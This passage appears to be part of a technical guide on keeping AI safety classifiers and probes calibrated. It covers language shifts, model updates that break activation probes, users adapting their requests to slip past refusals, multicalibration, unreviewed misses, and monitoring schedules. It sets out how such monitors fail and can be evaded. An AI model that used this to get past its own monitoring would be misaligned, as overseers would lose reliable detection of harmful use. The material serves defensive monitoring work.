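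A change of language is the best-measured case. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The study compared each model's results on the same items in English and 13 other languages. It also set a confidence threshold for each model above which 95% of its English answers were correct, then applied that threshold to the other languages.

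| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled in Tamil, from 5% to 10%. On content-safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average and confidence by 1.3. Swahili safety items had the widest gap, with confidence falling 11.6 points less than accuracy.

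Setting a new threshold for each language helped. Accuracy above the threshold was 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and 94.9% with 500. But only 60% of the models' Tamil answers then passed the threshold, compared with 85% in English, because the models' confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil. Machine-translated test sets can hide the problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on items that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model, compared with 4.1 points on human translations.

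Calibration also depends on which chatbot a guard is checking. When Liu and colleagues sorted responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that generated them, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since each model supplied only part of the test set.

Probes can also fail when the monitored model is updated, because the new version may represent the same text with different internal numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding noise to the embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text) that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's ranking became no better than guessing, and its ECE rose from 1.2% to as much as 22.6%. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a team monitoring only confidence could have missed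 the failure.

These results don't show how much damage a real update would do. The paper describes the noise that caused the collapse as a rotation of about one degree, but by its own formula, random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions would rotate an embedding by about 31 degrees. A probe still isn't guaranteed to work on a new model version, and Sahoo and colleagues sensibly recommend retraining it with every update and testing it on newly labelled data.

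Post-hoc calibration can itself fail when the data change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested one calibrator that did well on data similar to the data it was fitted to, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on different mathematics datasets.

### Users who adapt to the classifier

Users who want harmful answers can notice which requests the system refuses and change what they send. Requests that get through are more likely to be repeated, so harmful requests can become more common among inputs with low scores. Future inputs then no longer resemble the calibration data, and neither the base-rate correction nor the conformal guarantee applies.

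*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample can help set a threshold but can't guarantee that later cases will resemble the cases in it. A team that expects users to adapt should therefore rely more on recent labels and less on the size of its original calibration set.

### Calibration within groups

A classifier can be calibrated overall and wrong for every group in its traffic. In this example, 1,000 requests have a score of 0.6.

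| Language | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Swahili | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The score of 0.6 is right on average, but it is too low for English requests and three times the actual rate of harm for Swahili ones. Even the average is right only for the current mix of languages. If half the requests with this score were in Swahili, 45% would be harmful.

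*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defined a stronger property called multicalibration. A team first specifies groups, which may overlap, such as Swahili requests, requests about biology and requests from new accounts. The classifier is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every group, up to a small allowed error.

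To achieve this, an algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the average score differs from the share of harmful inputs. It shifts those scores to remove the difference, then looks again, because the shift may have miscalibrated the scores for another group. In the example, it would replace the score of 0.6 with 0.7 for English and 0.2 for Swahili, lowering the Brier score on these requests by 0.04. A large enough correction always lowers the expected Brier score, which can't go below zero, so the search eventually ends.

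The corrected scores would stay calibrated if Swahili's share of traffic grew to half. *HappyMap* (2023) explains when multicalibration carries over to a new population. The true probability for each input must stay the same, and the chosen groups must be able to describe the change in the mix of inputs. Multicalibration therefore helps with some kinds of covariate shift, but not with concept shift or with a group that nobody thought to include.

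The guarantee also applies only to groups that are large enough and that the system can identify from its data. According to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), a small group can be badly miscalibrated while the usual measure stays low. A 50-point error in a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic adds only 0.0005 to that measure. Reporting the worst group's ECE avoids this problem, but chance can make a small group look worse than it is.

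Multicalibration also doesn't make recall equal across groups. If the recall gap in OpenAI's image classifier comes from poorer ranking rather than from scores that are too low, multicalibration wouldn't close it.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It takes a list of features and finds the miscalibrated groups itself. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation, it improved ECE on 86% of 120 production models, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% on the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

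### Cases that nobody reviews

Reviewers usually see only the cases that a classifier flags, a situation called selective labels, so they can count its false alarms but not its misses. If it starts to miss a new kind of harm, the flagged cases may look the same as before. A team that recalibrates only on flagged cases will not learn whether low scores are calibrated.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from statistical research that uses AI-generated labels. The AI's positive labels were about 95% correct, yet the estimated effect was nearly 40% too low. The AI missed about 22 positive cases for every false positive, so checking only the positive labels would have found little wrong.

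The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases and record each one's probability of being chosen. Each reviewed case is weighted by 1 divided by that probability. In the next example, a team reviews all the flagged requests, a tenth of the borderline ones and one in 500 of the rest.

| Requests | Total | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
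| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Borderline | 8,000 | 800 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Low-scoring | 990,000 | 1,980 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Without the weights, the classifier seems to have caught 600 of 617 harmful requests, or 97%. With them, the estimate is 600 of 1,260, or 48%. This estimate is imprecise because a single low-scoring case represents 500, and the true recall could plausibly be from about 17% to 78%. But it does show that the 97% can't be trusted.

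*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, estimates misses this way from logged sampling probabilities. It limits extreme weights to make the estimate more stable, but this can bias the estimate. The method works only if every case has some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore sets a minimum sampling probability, even for content that has no score.

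### Monitoring and refitting

Some warning signs can be detected without labels, such as a change in the average score or in the share of inputs flagged. But broad measures can miss changes that matter for safety. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on online comments and found that monitors for specific risks, such as attacks on people's identity, detected changes that a general comparison of the text missed.

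In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a full cycle of monitoring and repair. They trained probes to estimate when a guard's verdict was wrong. When the estimated error rate rose, an alarm sounded, and the team would label some recent cases, refit the probes, and accept the new version only if it passed a test on other cases. In 100 simulated changes in traffic, the cycle kept performance within five percentage points of the original standard 79 times, using a median of 600 labels.

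The alarm went off in every run of a separate test, but typically only after the new kind of content had reached 11.5% of traffic. A harm that affects one request in 1,000 could therefore go unnoticed. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several changes one after another, two of the later ones set off no alarm. Unlabelled monitoring is useful for deciding when to review sooner, but it can't replace regular random reviews.

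Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a test that controls the false-alarm rate over continuous monitoring, though it can be slow to detect a change after a long stable period. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a chart that accumulates evidence of miscalibration from predictions and outcomes. The team has to decide in advance how large a change would matter.

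A reasonable schedule for a busy service would be:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Daily | Track the average score and the share flagged, by product and language |
| Weekly | Review flagged cases and a random sample of the others, and record the sampling probabilities |
| Monthly | Compare scores with outcomes by score band and group, refit if necessary, then test the result on the next month's cases |
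| Before launching a new product, language, policy or model version | Label a fresh sample, recalibrate, and retrain any probe that reads the model's activations |

A service that finds only five harmful cases a month would need to combine several months before refitting. An unexplained jump in the share flagged is a reason to label more cases early. A refit is due when the labels show any of the following:

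- The number of harmful cases in a simple random sample differs from the sum of the scores by more than chance would explain. If the scores add up to 40, chance would typically move the count by about 6.
- The classifier makes more confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* measures these as the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.
- The scores no longer match the outcomes for one group or product, even if they still match overall.

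The pattern of errors helps show which repair is needed. If the odds of harm have changed by the same factor at every score, the base-rate correction may be enough. If the factor varies but the scores still rank inputs well, the team can fit a new map from scores to probabilities. If recall has fallen at the same false-positive rate, recalibration won't help and the classifier needs retraining.

Developers often retrain classifiers on examples chosen for their difficulty. Xin and colleagues retrained on likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases, and raised recall on a new hate-speech dataset from 71% to 85%. Such examples don't represent ordinary traffic, so the retrained classifier needs calibrating again on a random sample of that traffic before anyone reads its scores as probabilities.
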